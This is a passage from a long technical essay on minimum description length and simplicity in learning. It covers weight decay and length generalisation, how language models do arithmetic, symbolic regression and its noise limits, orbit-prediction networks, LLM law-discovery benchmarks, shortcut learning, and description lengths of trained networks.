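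Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a theoretical reason why small weights might favour short programs. If every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.1, then each nonzero weight adds at least a minimum amount to the penalty, so a small penalty means few nonzero weights and little room for information. For networks that can apply the same layers as often as they need, Musat proved that the smallest possible penalty for computing a function grows in proportion to K / log₂ K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function.

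That answers the *War and Peace* objection for weights of fixed precision. But the theorem holds only in the limit of very long programs, and the golden networks for formal languages take only a few hundred bits to encode. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which training may not find.

Modular addition is a finite table, so the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and none are longer. When a network is tested on longer inputs than it was trained on, weight decay can do harm. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on longer ones. Performance on the longer texts peaked early and then declined as training went on. Without weight decay, the peak came later and the best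 score was 55 per cent higher, though performance still declined afterwards. Dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the network's signals during training, reduced the problem considerably. A larger model that they trained further with dropout could find a hidden sentence in texts 64 times as long as its training texts.

The design of the network can matter as much as the penalty. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained a network that repeatedly combines neighbouring pieces of a sequence until one remains. They tested it on 21 tasks from regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. It got 100 per cent of the longer test strings right in 18 tasks, and at least 99.9 per cent in the other three after training on somewhat longer strings. These tasks are easier in one respect than recognising aⁿbⁿ,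 which requires counting and is not regular. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes gradient-trained networks that do arithmetic on inputs much longer than any in training, but their training data included every intermediate step.

These successes weaken the premise that gradient descent does not find short solutions, but they do not refute it, because the designers had already built much of the rule's structure into the network or the training data. A programming language with the right building blocks gives program search a similar advantage.

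### How language models add

General-purpose language models get no such help with arithmetic, and Chollet argues that they estimate a sum from similar sums in their training data. Researchers have looked inside the models to see how they do arithmetic without writing out steps or running code.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that together produce the right answer. They traced these rules to individual neurons. For example, one neuron promotes the answers "5", "05" and "005", and they classified it as responding to results between 4 and 6. This resembles Chollet's description, although a rule that covers a range of results is more general than a stored sum.

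*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28 neurons in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B compute the sum of two numbers from periodic features like those in the grokked networks. The model reuses its ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months. When the researchers altered these features to steer the model towards another answer, they had to amplify the change tenfold, and they suspect that later layers also affect the result. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

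The errors suggest that the model has learned roughly the right procedure in an inexact form. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews work by Wen and colleagues, who found that mistakes in adding numbers of around ten digits tend to be off by one. The model keeps something like a running carry as a continuous quantity, and noise sometimes pushes it across the boundary to the next digit. A program that stored the carry as a whole number could not fail in this way.

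The procedure a model learns also depends on choices unrelated to arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether models trained only on addition developed periodic features depended on how the researchers split numbers into tokens. When each number was a single token, it also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small Transformer trained on products of two four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used each space to work out the carry for the next digit. The researchers see no conflict with the studies that found no systematic carrying in large language models, because those models' training data never forced them to learn it.

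## Experiments on recovering formulas from data

Symbolic regression searches for a formula, including its constants, that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression fixes the form of the curve in advance and adjusts only the constants. Formulas are a good test of the case for short programs because many laws of physics fit on one line, and researchers can check whether a method finds a law they already know.

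### Scoring a formula in bits

A computer can store a formula as a tree. In the tree for θx², where θ is a constant that the program adjusts, the top node is a multiplication. Its two branches are θ and a second multiplication, which has x on both branches. Alice can send the tree by listing its five nodes from the top, as × θ × x x. Bob can rebuild it without brackets because he knows how many branches each symbol has. If they use eight symbols (the four arithmetic operations, powers, exponentials, x and θ), each node takes 3 bits.

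Suppose Alice rolls a ball down a slope and records how far it has gone after each second. Her readings are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. She considers two formulas for the distance after x seconds, θx and θx², and gives θ its best value in each. If the errors follow a bell curve, correcting a prediction that is off by e metres takes about 0.72e² bits, plus a number of bits that is the same for every formula.

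| Formula | Bits for the formula | Bits for the misses, first three readings | Total | Bits for the misses, all five readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θx | 9 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 21.8 |
| θx² | 15 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

(The table leaves out the bits for the value of θ, which are nearly the same for both formulas.)

MDL selects θx after three readings and θx² after five. The second formula is the right law for a ball with constant acceleration. The choice matters most for predictions beyond the readings. If Alice fits both formulas to the first three readings, θx predicts 12 metres after ten seconds and θx² predicts 46 metres.

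A score that counted only parameters would treat the two formulas as equally complex, since each has one. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) gives this as the reason why the usual statistical criteria suit curves of fixed form but not searches over formulas. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes the score that replaces them. A formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols adds k log n to the score, and encoding the values of its constants and the data's deviations from the formula adds more. The score depends on the list of symbols, as description lengths always depend on the language.

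Most earlier methods listed the most accurate formula of each size and left the user to choose among them. Desmond objects that the rules people use for this choice have no rigorous justification and can change the result completely.

### Searching for the formula

As with programs, gradient descent can't move smoothly from one formula to another, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Recovering a formula from data is NP-hard in general.

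Genetic search, the most common method, keeps a population of formulas, discards those that fit badly, and makes new ones by altering nodes or swapping branches between trees. The Bayesian machine scientist, which Guimerà and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeatedly makes a random change to a formula and tends to keep changes that shorten the total description. Exhaustive search tries every formula up to a certain size, and the version Desmond describes ranks them by description length. In search guided by a language model, the model receives descriptions of the variables and proposes formulas, and a program fits their constants and scores them. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) ran this cycle up to 1,000 times per problem.

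Exhaustive search can't miss a good formula within its range, but the range is small. Desmond reports that covering all formulas of up to about ten nodes, where a straight line has five, takes some 200 processor-hours, and that even far more computing power would add only about one node.

Desmond also compared this search with five leading programs on 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve of the normal distribution. Exhaustive search found the formula in its simplest form, with seven nodes. Operon, a genetic search program, found an equivalent formula with eleven. The other four programs, including the widely used PySR, returned only approximations. This is a single problem, small enough for exhaustive search to solve. But the data were plentiful and noise-free, so the other four failed because of their search rather than a lack of data.

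### How much noise is too much

Even a perfect search can fail if the measurements are noisy. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out when this happens. They generated data from known formulas with two variables, each between −2 and 2, and added random noise. The Bayesian machine scientist searched for the formula with the shortest total description. They called the true formula learnable from a dataset if no other formula gave a shorter description of the data.

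For one of the formulas, the experiment used 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Up to a noise of about 0.6, the true formula always gave the shortest description. Above that, another formula gave a shorter description for some datasets, and above 2 this happened for nearly all of them. Beyond about 3, most of the formulas the search returned were trivial or very simple, such as a constant.

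The limit comes from a competition between the true formula and a constant. The true formula takes more bits to write down but saves bits on the errors, and the saving shrinks as the noise grows. Let N be the number of points, V the variance of the true formula's values over the range, k the number of its constants and s the size of the noise. Let Δ be the extra length of the true formula in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. When the noise is large, the true formula saves about NV/2s² nats on the errors. It costs Δ extra nats for the formula and ½(k − 1) ln N for its additional constants. The saving and the cost are equal when

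s = √(NV / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)).

For a formula with two constants that is 10 nats longer than the trivial one, the noise limit is about twice the spread of the formula's own values with 100 data points, and about four times the spread with 400. The limit grows without bound as data are added, so enough data can overcome any fixed amount of noise. It is an upper bound on the actual threshold, since a third formula could overtake the true one at a lower noise level, but the two were close in the experiments.

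Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the limit, no method can recover the true formula from the data alone, because a different formula describes the data more briefly. But a physicist who already expects a certain kind of law can recognise it in noisier data, because that expectation in effect gives the law a shorter code, which makes Δ smaller.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also compared the predictions of the shortest description with those of a neural network trained on the same points.

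| Noise | Formula with the shortest description | Its predictions | The network's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The true one | As accurate as the noise allows | Worse, and they stop improving as the noise falls |
| Near the limit | Sometimes the true one | Worse than the noise allows | Worse than the noise allows |
| High | Too simple | About as accurate as the noise allows | About as accurate as the noise allows |

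At low noise, the network interpolates inexactly between the data points even if the points themselves are perfect, whereas the true formula is exact there too. At high noise, the measurement errors are much larger than the differences between models, so choosing the wrong formula does little harm.

The comparison favours the formulas in some ways. The networks had only four layers of ten units. The main test formulas came from the same probability distribution that the Bayesian machine scientist uses to decide which formulas are plausible, although the researchers also tried one that did not. Every dataset came from a fairly simple formula.

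The test points came from the same range as the training points, so the experiment measured interpolation. The networks used rectified linear units, so their outputs can only continue in straight lines far enough outside that range, as in the example of the squares. The true formula stays correct there, but a wrong formula may be as inaccurate as a network. For example, θx fitted to the ball's first three readings underestimates the distance after ten seconds by about as much as a network that continued in a straight line would.

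### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Around 1600 Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

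They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

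The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

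The odd formulas are the best short fits that PySR could find to inaccurate predictions, and are probably not laws that the network follows. A different sample of inaccurate predictions gives a different fit. The experiment shows more firmly that the network did not carry over anything like Newton's law to a task where it would have helped. Three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor predictions in a small test, where they were given 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force without being told what those values represented.

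Newton's law was of little use for the original training task. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each moved in an exact ellipse, and a network that can continue ellipses predicts such data just as well without the law. The law would start to save bits if the same model also had to account for forces, moons or tides. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. A network they fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the list of moves often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded legal next moves.

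Two replies followed in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the network's data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces.

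Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and tested which physical quantities they could compute from the networks' internal signals with a linear formula. A score of 1 means the formula gives the quantity exactly.

| Earlier positions the network could see | Reading of the force | Reading of the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

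The network that saw 100 positions in effect found Kepler's description, and the one that saw two found Newton's. Kepler's description predicted more accurately over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Training for prediction alone would therefore not lead a network to the force law. Newton's law determines the next position from the last two, so the researchers supplied part of the law by limiting the network to two positions.

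Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal signals. In 50 tests under changed conditions, the resulting force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning the whole network. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and they found that fine-tuning on this data had weakened the network's signals for speed and distance.

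Their estimates were off by 24.5 per cent on average, and the formula that symbolic regression extracted from them contained a 1/r² term along with other terms that are not in Newton's law.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as having learned a law. Vafa and colleagues had argued that reading a quantity off a network's signals doesn't show that the network uses it. Both findings can be true, because the force can be roughly read from inside the network even if the network can't apply it to a new task. That inability matters more for the argument about short descriptions, because the main benefit of a compact law is that it carries over to new problems.

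### Benchmarks that try to rule out recall

Many tests of symbolic regression use equations from physics textbooks, especially a set of 100 from Richard Feynman's lectures. These tests don't work well for language models, which may have learned the equations in training. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found that a small model's error on the Feynman problems dropped suddenly within its first few attempts, which suggests recall rather than gradual discovery.

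They therefore built 239 new problems. They made 111 by rearranging a known equation to solve for a different variable, and the other 128 by adding invented terms to a known scientific model. One example adds kA²/(1 + βA⁴) to the equation for the speed of a chemical reaction, where A is a concentration and k and β are constants. When they released the benchmark in April 2025, the best systems used language models that are now well out of date, and solved 31.5 per cent of the first group and 28.1 per cent of the second. *A-SR* (2026) cautions that the benchmark reduces but does not remove the risk of recall, because a rearranged equation can still look familiar.

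In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) later found a different problem with the invented equations. They wrote a simple search that uses no language model and no information about what the variables mean. It builds a formula by adding one term at a time, up to five, from a fixed list of 10 to 60 terms such as powers, exponentials and sines. They counted a problem as solved if more than 95 per cent of the predictions inside the training range were within 1 per cent of the true value.

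| Source of candidate terms | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PySR, published result | 29.5% |
| SR-Scientist, the best published system using a language model | 63.6% |
| Fixed list | 77.7% |
| Language model only | 49.8% |
| Fixed list plus language model | 77.3% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% |
| Powers and products plus language model | 58.1% |

The language model helped a great deal when the list lacked useful terms, but not at all when it was complete. Meaningful variable names also improved the model's results. When Yao and colleagues replaced them with x₁, x₂ and so on, the model's score on its own fell from 49.8 to 41.1 per cent. The benchmark's equations are new, but most are built from familiar parts, so a high score doesn't show that a model has contributed scientific knowledge.

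In the same experiment, the fixed list solved 77.7 per cent of the problems inside the training range. On a much stricter test, only 39.5 per cent of its formulas were nearly exact both inside and outside that range. Ten automated judgments agreed unanimously that the structure was correct in 19.8 per cent. Many of the formulas were therefore good approximations that, like fitted curves, were less reliable outside the training range.

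Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen LLMs on 118 problems from current research instead of textbooks. They first checked which published formulas the models could write down from the variable names alone. All the models could do this for 11 problems, and none could for 46.

In one part of the test, the models looked for formulas that fit real data better than published ones. GPT-6 did best, averaging 51 on a scale where the best published formula scores 50 and a perfect fit scores 100. In the other part, Huang and colleagues altered each published law, usually by adding a term, and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered version. GPT-6 recovered 42 per cent of the altered laws in full, and 39 per cent in the 46 cases where no model could recall the original. The average over all models was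 about 13 per cent. Recalling the published law helped models find the familiar part of the altered law but hardly helped with the new part. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models found the published form and none found the full altered law.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated two-dimensional world with its own laws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out that gravity there falls off as 1/r but missed a constant drift that pushed everything north.

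Huang and colleagues also had an automated judge check each formula against scientific constraints from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one satisfied more of the constraints only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In one nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. A description-length score would penalise the extra terms such a peak requires, but it cannot rule out a false formula that is both short and accurate on the available data.

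Benchmarks can also become unreliable when no language models are involved. According to *ERBench* (2026), researchers could no longer compare new algorithms fairly on SRBench, the field's standard test, once its evaluation data was public.

### Where there is no short formula to find

Symbolic regression works best with a few variables that somebody has already chosen and measured. A formula that uses each of ten variables once has at least 19 nodes, far too many for exhaustive search. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a formula that used each of them once would have more than 6,000 nodes. A formula that used only a few of them would be short but useless for recognising a bird, which can appear anywhere in the picture.

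A network can sometimes reduce such data to a few quantities first. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict simulated gas flows, then estimated the gas's energy from the networks' internal signals. For one simulation, symbolic regression turned these estimates into the formula E = 1.48P, where E is the energy and P the pressure, close to the true value of 1.5P. For a simulated supernova, which the networks predicted badly, symbolic regression returned a physically impossible formula, so the network's errors carry over into the formula.

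Data can follow a short rule without having a short formula. Newton's law fits on one line and determines a planet's whole orbit, but no finite combination of ordinary functions gives the planet's position on its ellipse as a function of time. A search limited to formulas for position cannot find an exact answer, so some systems search for the differential equation instead. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open how well formulas can describe data of this kind.

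Real measurements may combine several of these difficulties. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a trial of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most methods did poorly. Such a result could mean that the search missed a formula, that noise hid it, or that no formula existed.

Text is a clear example of data without a short formula. To predict the next word of an English sentence, a model needs some information about each common word. At only 100 bits per word, a vocabulary of 20,000 words would take 2 million bits, not counting grammar or knowledge of the world. A symbolic model of English could still exist, but it would be an enormous program, and methods that search for one-line formulas would not find it.

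## Experiments where the shortest description misleads

For formal languages and laws of physics, the shortest accurate description was often the true rule. In other data it may be a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. Marty and colleagues worked out when a learner that follows MDL would rely on one, then checked whether neural networks do the same.

Their learner picks the model that minimises

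L(model) + N × (excess bits per label),

where N is the number of training examples. The excess is how many more bits, on average, the model needs for a label than the true probabilities would. Some labels may be uncertain even under the true probabilities, but the bits for that uncertainty are the same for every model, so they don't affect the choice. Otherwise the formula is the ordinary two-part code, averaged over the datasets of N examples that the source might produce.

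### How the choice changes with the amount of data

The bits for the model are counted once, while the excess bits add up with every example. Suppose Alice has three bird classifiers. The first looks only at the background. The second looks only at the bird, so it works on any background. The third uses every cue in the photographs, including marks left by particular cameras, some of which took most of their pictures at sea.

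| Classifier | Bits for the model | Excess bits per label | Total, 1,000 photographs | Total, 10,000 | Total, 100,000 | Total, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50 | 0.25 | 300 | 2,550 | 25,050 | 250,050 |
| Bird | 850 | 0.05 | 900 | 1,350 | 5,850 | 50,850 |
| Every cue | 10,850 | 0 | 10,850 | 10,850 | 10,850 | 10,850 |

Two models have the same total description length when the number of photographs, N, equals the difference in their model bits divided by the difference in their excess bits per photograph. The background classifier and the robust classifier tie at 800/0.2 = 4,000 photographs, and the robust classifier ties with the one that uses every cue at 10,000/0.05 = 200,000. The robust classifier has the shortest total only between these sizes. With less data, MDL selects the background classifier. With more, it selects the classifier that uses every cue, which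 may fail on pictures from a new camera.

The range can also disappear. If the third classifier took fewer than 1,050 bits, it would overtake the background classifier before the robust one did. And if every water bird in the training photographs had water behind it, and every land bird had land, the background classifier would waste no bits and would have the shortest total however many photographs Alice collected from the same source.

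Giving the model's bits more weight, as Zhu and Srebro suggest for noisy data, moves the range up without increasing the ratio between its ends. At λ = 2 it runs from 8,000 to 400,000 photographs. A learner with 300,000 would switch from using every cue to using the bird, but one with 5,000 would switch from using the bird to using the background.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images in which they could control each cue. A network classifies handwritten digits from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000, as below 5 or as 5 and above. The images fall into two groups. In the first, low digits are green and high ones red, and in the second the colours are reversed. The network's input does not include the group.

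In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the first group. A model that uses colour alone is right 75 per cent of the time and needs 0.81 extra bits to encode each label, while the digit's shape predicts every label. Colour is much easier to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will use it on small datasets and switch to shape on larger ones.

In the other experiment the two groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless. The researchers reversed 15 per cent of the labels at random and coloured each digit to match its final label. A model that uses shape cannot predict the reversals, so it needs an extra 0.61 bits per label. Each image also carried a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels, chosen from 50 patterns that appear only in its group. A model that has memorised all 100 patterns can work out the group, and the group and the colour together give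 every label, including the reversed ones. The theory predicts that networks will rely on shape until there is enough data for the bits saved on labels to exceed the bits needed to memorise the watermarks.

To estimate how many bits each cue takes to learn, the researchers shuffled all the other cues among the images. They trained networks on more and more of these shuffled images, computed the prequential code length, and used the regret as L(model). They then measured the bits needed to encode the labels of held-out images from the original mixture. They also counted networks trained on fewer images as candidates, which had a smaller regret but made worse predictions.

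They then trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the original mixture. To see which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976. For example, networks switched to shape at a smaller dataset size when the colours were less reliable. According to the formula and the paper's main text, more watermark patterns should delay the switch away from shape, although one of the paper's captions has this backwards.

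The networks switched gradually, not all at once as the theory predicts, because a real network can mix types of cue and each of the theory's candidate models uses only one. The test is also somewhat circular, since a cue counts as simple here if a network of the same kind learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for separate cues predict which cue a network relies on when several are available. That is useful, but it doesn't show that networks minimise description length in a code chosen independently of them.

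### More data, and more varied data

More data makes the networks more robust in the first experiment but eventually makes them less robust in the second, and Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the dataset can work as a form of regularisation. Alice could not detect the harmful switch by testing on held-out images from the same source, because accuracy on those images improves when a network starts to use the watermarks.

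In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) found a similar problem in census data from 2024. They trained a linear classifier on about 65,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on Texans. An L1 penalty controlled how many of the 711 features it used. The accuracies below give both income groups equal weight.

| Features used | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
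|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 features perform almost equally well on the Californian data, but in Texas the smaller model is better by nearly ten percentage points, so a preference for simple models helped here.

Aaronson and colleagues also extend the Occam bound to some cases where the source changes. The guarantee still holds if the features used by the learned rule and the true rule keep the same joint distribution, even if everything else changes. A rule that uses few features therefore needs less to stay the same. But the condition fails for a classifier that recognises water birds by their background, because the relation between birds and backgrounds changes.

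Variety in the photographs can matter more than their number. If the labels are otherwise predictable, relying on the background wastes 0.25 bits per label when it misleads in about 4 per cent of the photographs. Raising this to 11 per cent doubles the waste, and the bird classifier then overtakes the background at about 1,800 photographs instead of 4,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data has a comparable effect, because the network already encodes part of the robust model. If pretraining supplied 600 of the 850 bits, the two would tie at 1,000 photographs. However, pretraining might also shorten the description of the unwanted cues.

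### Would a symbolic learner avoid the shortcut?

A symbolic learner that follows MDL minimises the same total. Yang, Li and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than the intended one. One of their examples is aⁿbⁿ, written as n 0s followed by n 1s. Suppose Alice has all 30 strings of one to four symbols, each marked as correct or incorrect. In Python she can list the two correct strings, `x in("01","0011")`, in 17 characters. The general rule, `n=len(x)//2;x=="0"*n+"1"*n`, takes 26. MDL selects the list, which rejects every longer string, even the correct ones. More examples of the same lengths would not help, since the list is never wrong about them. Adding all strings of up to eight symbols would help, because the list would then take 37 characters, more than the general rule.

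*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) reports a similar failure with text. In the only example, the input "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" became "wor", and the intended rule was to keep everything before the first capital letter. Keeping the first three characters fits the example just as well, and for an input that began "htvpA" the system returned "htv" instead of "htvp".

Du (2026), in *When Is Program Structure Required?*, tested symbolic search. Each task shows strings before and after two replacement rules are applied, and the solver must find a program that makes the same changes. In one task, the rules replace "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". A single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" gives the same result. But the two rules turn "wbawex" into "wbayzw", while the single rule leaves it unchanged.

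Du ran a search that tries one-rule programs first on 120 such tasks, each with six examples:

| Examples shown | Tasks in which the program fits all six | Tasks in which it also gets two unseen examples right |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule can explain all six | 120 | 0 |
| One example changed to rule out every single rule | 95 | 87 |

The zero was guaranteed because Du chose the unseen examples to include one that the one-rule programs get wrong. The second row is more informative because changing one example in six made most of the programs pass, while the search, the language and the preference for short programs stayed the same. In the remaining 25 tasks, the search ran out of its ten seconds of processor time. The replacement language is tiny, so the results may not carry over to richer languages.

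On the images with watermarks, a symbolic learner might even do worse than a network. A program can store the 100 patterns in 3,200 bits and needs only a few more lines to combine the group with the colour. Chollet estimated that a hand-written program that recognises digits by their shape would take thousands of lines. In an ordinary programming language, the watermark program would be both shorter and more accurate on the training images, so the shape-based program would not have the shortest total description length at any dataset size.

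### Changing the language or the data

A language with a digit recogniser built in would make the robust program short, but its designer would have to know that shape is what matters. Concepts can also go wrong in systems where a network recognises them and fixed logical rules use them. The network can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls a reasoning shortcut. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that confuses the two will always stop correctly, but it will fail when a new rule treats them differently.

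Another option is to restrict what the learner can read. Yang, Li and colleagues trained Transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. One learner saw all the working so far, and the other saw only the subproblem it was solving. The researchers planted shortcuts in the full working, such as an intermediate result that equalled the final answer throughout training. Both learners did well on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When the shortcuts no longer held, the first learner's accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent across the six versions of the test, while the second scored between 86.0 and 99.7 per cent.

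They also prove that if a rule fits the training data and is shorter than every rule that reads only the subproblem, it must depend on the surrounding text. Otherwise it would give the same answers when it read only the subproblem, so it would be one of those rules and could not be shorter than all of them. The restriction works because the designers knew which text was irrelevant, and it is harder to know which parts of a photograph are.

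Where nobody knows this in advance, more varied data may help. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) trained a network to write logical rules from examples. Each training problem included three misleading features that agreed with the label in one half of the examples and disagreed with it in the other. In later tests with up to 32 misleading features, accuracy stayed above 92 per cent. This is weak evidence, because some of those features agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, so a rule that used them could also have scored well.

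An intervention changes one feature and leaves the others alone. Marty and colleagues in effect intervened when they shuffled the colours and watermarks to estimate how many bits it takes to learn shape, since a network trained on those images could learn nothing else. Alice could do the same by pasting her birds onto random backgrounds, if she already suspected the backgrounds.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that data from two additional environments can be enough to identify which variables cause which. The proof assumes that there are no causal loops and that each causal relation is the same everywhere, as when a minimum wage affects employment in the same way in different regions. MDL makes no such assumption. In the first experiment, an MDL learner given each digit's group could predict every label from the group and the colour. That rule is very short,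 but it would be useless for a third group with its own colours.

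## Measuring the description length of trained networks

The experiments with coloured digits used the regret of a small network as a proxy for L(model). The same measurement on larger networks tests the premise that a big parametric model has a long description. A network's parameter count gives its length in just one code, an inefficient one, and researchers have found much shorter codes for networks with millions of parameters.

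### Why the parameter count misleads

Blier and Ollivier compared several ways of sending the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. In each case, the message includes the model.

| Code | MNIST, bits | Accuracy on new images | CIFAR-10, bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| 32 bits for each weight | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
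| Weights compressed for storage | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| A few numbers along random directions | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

("Over" marks rows that leave out the bits for the labels given the model. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the variational code.)

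In the fourth row, training adjusts only a few numbers. Each number moves all the weights at once along a random direction, which Bob can generate himself. On MNIST, 290 such numbers were enough for 90 per cent accuracy, and at 32 bits each they take 9,280 bits.

The variational code describes each weight by a range of values, as the PAC-Bayes bound does, and training minimises the total length directly. Blier and Ollivier were surprised to find that it gave longer descriptions than the prequential code, which was not optimised for length. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and classified new images poorly.

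In the prequential code, the best network for CIFAR-10 used about 0.9 bits per label, compared with 3.3 in a plain list. The receiver already has the random starting weights and the training procedure, so the message only has to supply what the network learns from the labels. The figure is still an upper limit on the description length. The network predicted so badly at the start that the running total did not fall below the plain list's until the network had seen 5,000 images, although after 1,000 images each new label already took fewer bits than in the list.

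The description length depends on the data as well as the network's design. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit random labels perfectly. But no code can shorten random labels, except by rare chance. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST with random labels and the variational objective, the description length rose to that of a plain list of the labels, and the weights ended up holding no information. With the true labels, the description was much shorter than the list, and about half of it was information in the weights.

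These figures cover only the labels, because Bob already has the images. They exclude the network's design and the rules for training on altered copies of the images, which Bob also has. The design and rules contain a good deal of human knowledge about pictures. A symbolic learner gets similar help from the building blocks of its language.

### Does the regret predict generalisation?

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested whether networks with a larger regret generalise worse. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, the weight decay, the number of images per training step, the random seed and the sample of 15,000 training images. For each network they computed the regret from up to 40 blocks of growing size. They then measured the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data.

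| Measure of complexity | Correlation with the gap in loss | Correlation with the gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in the weights and internal signals, combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Information in the weights alone | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The figures for the two rival measures come from an earlier study with the same settings, and the correlations cover only networks that got more than 85 per cent of their training labels right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, the correlations across 99 networks were of similar strength, but the calculations for the two rival measures did not finish within the 48-hour limit.

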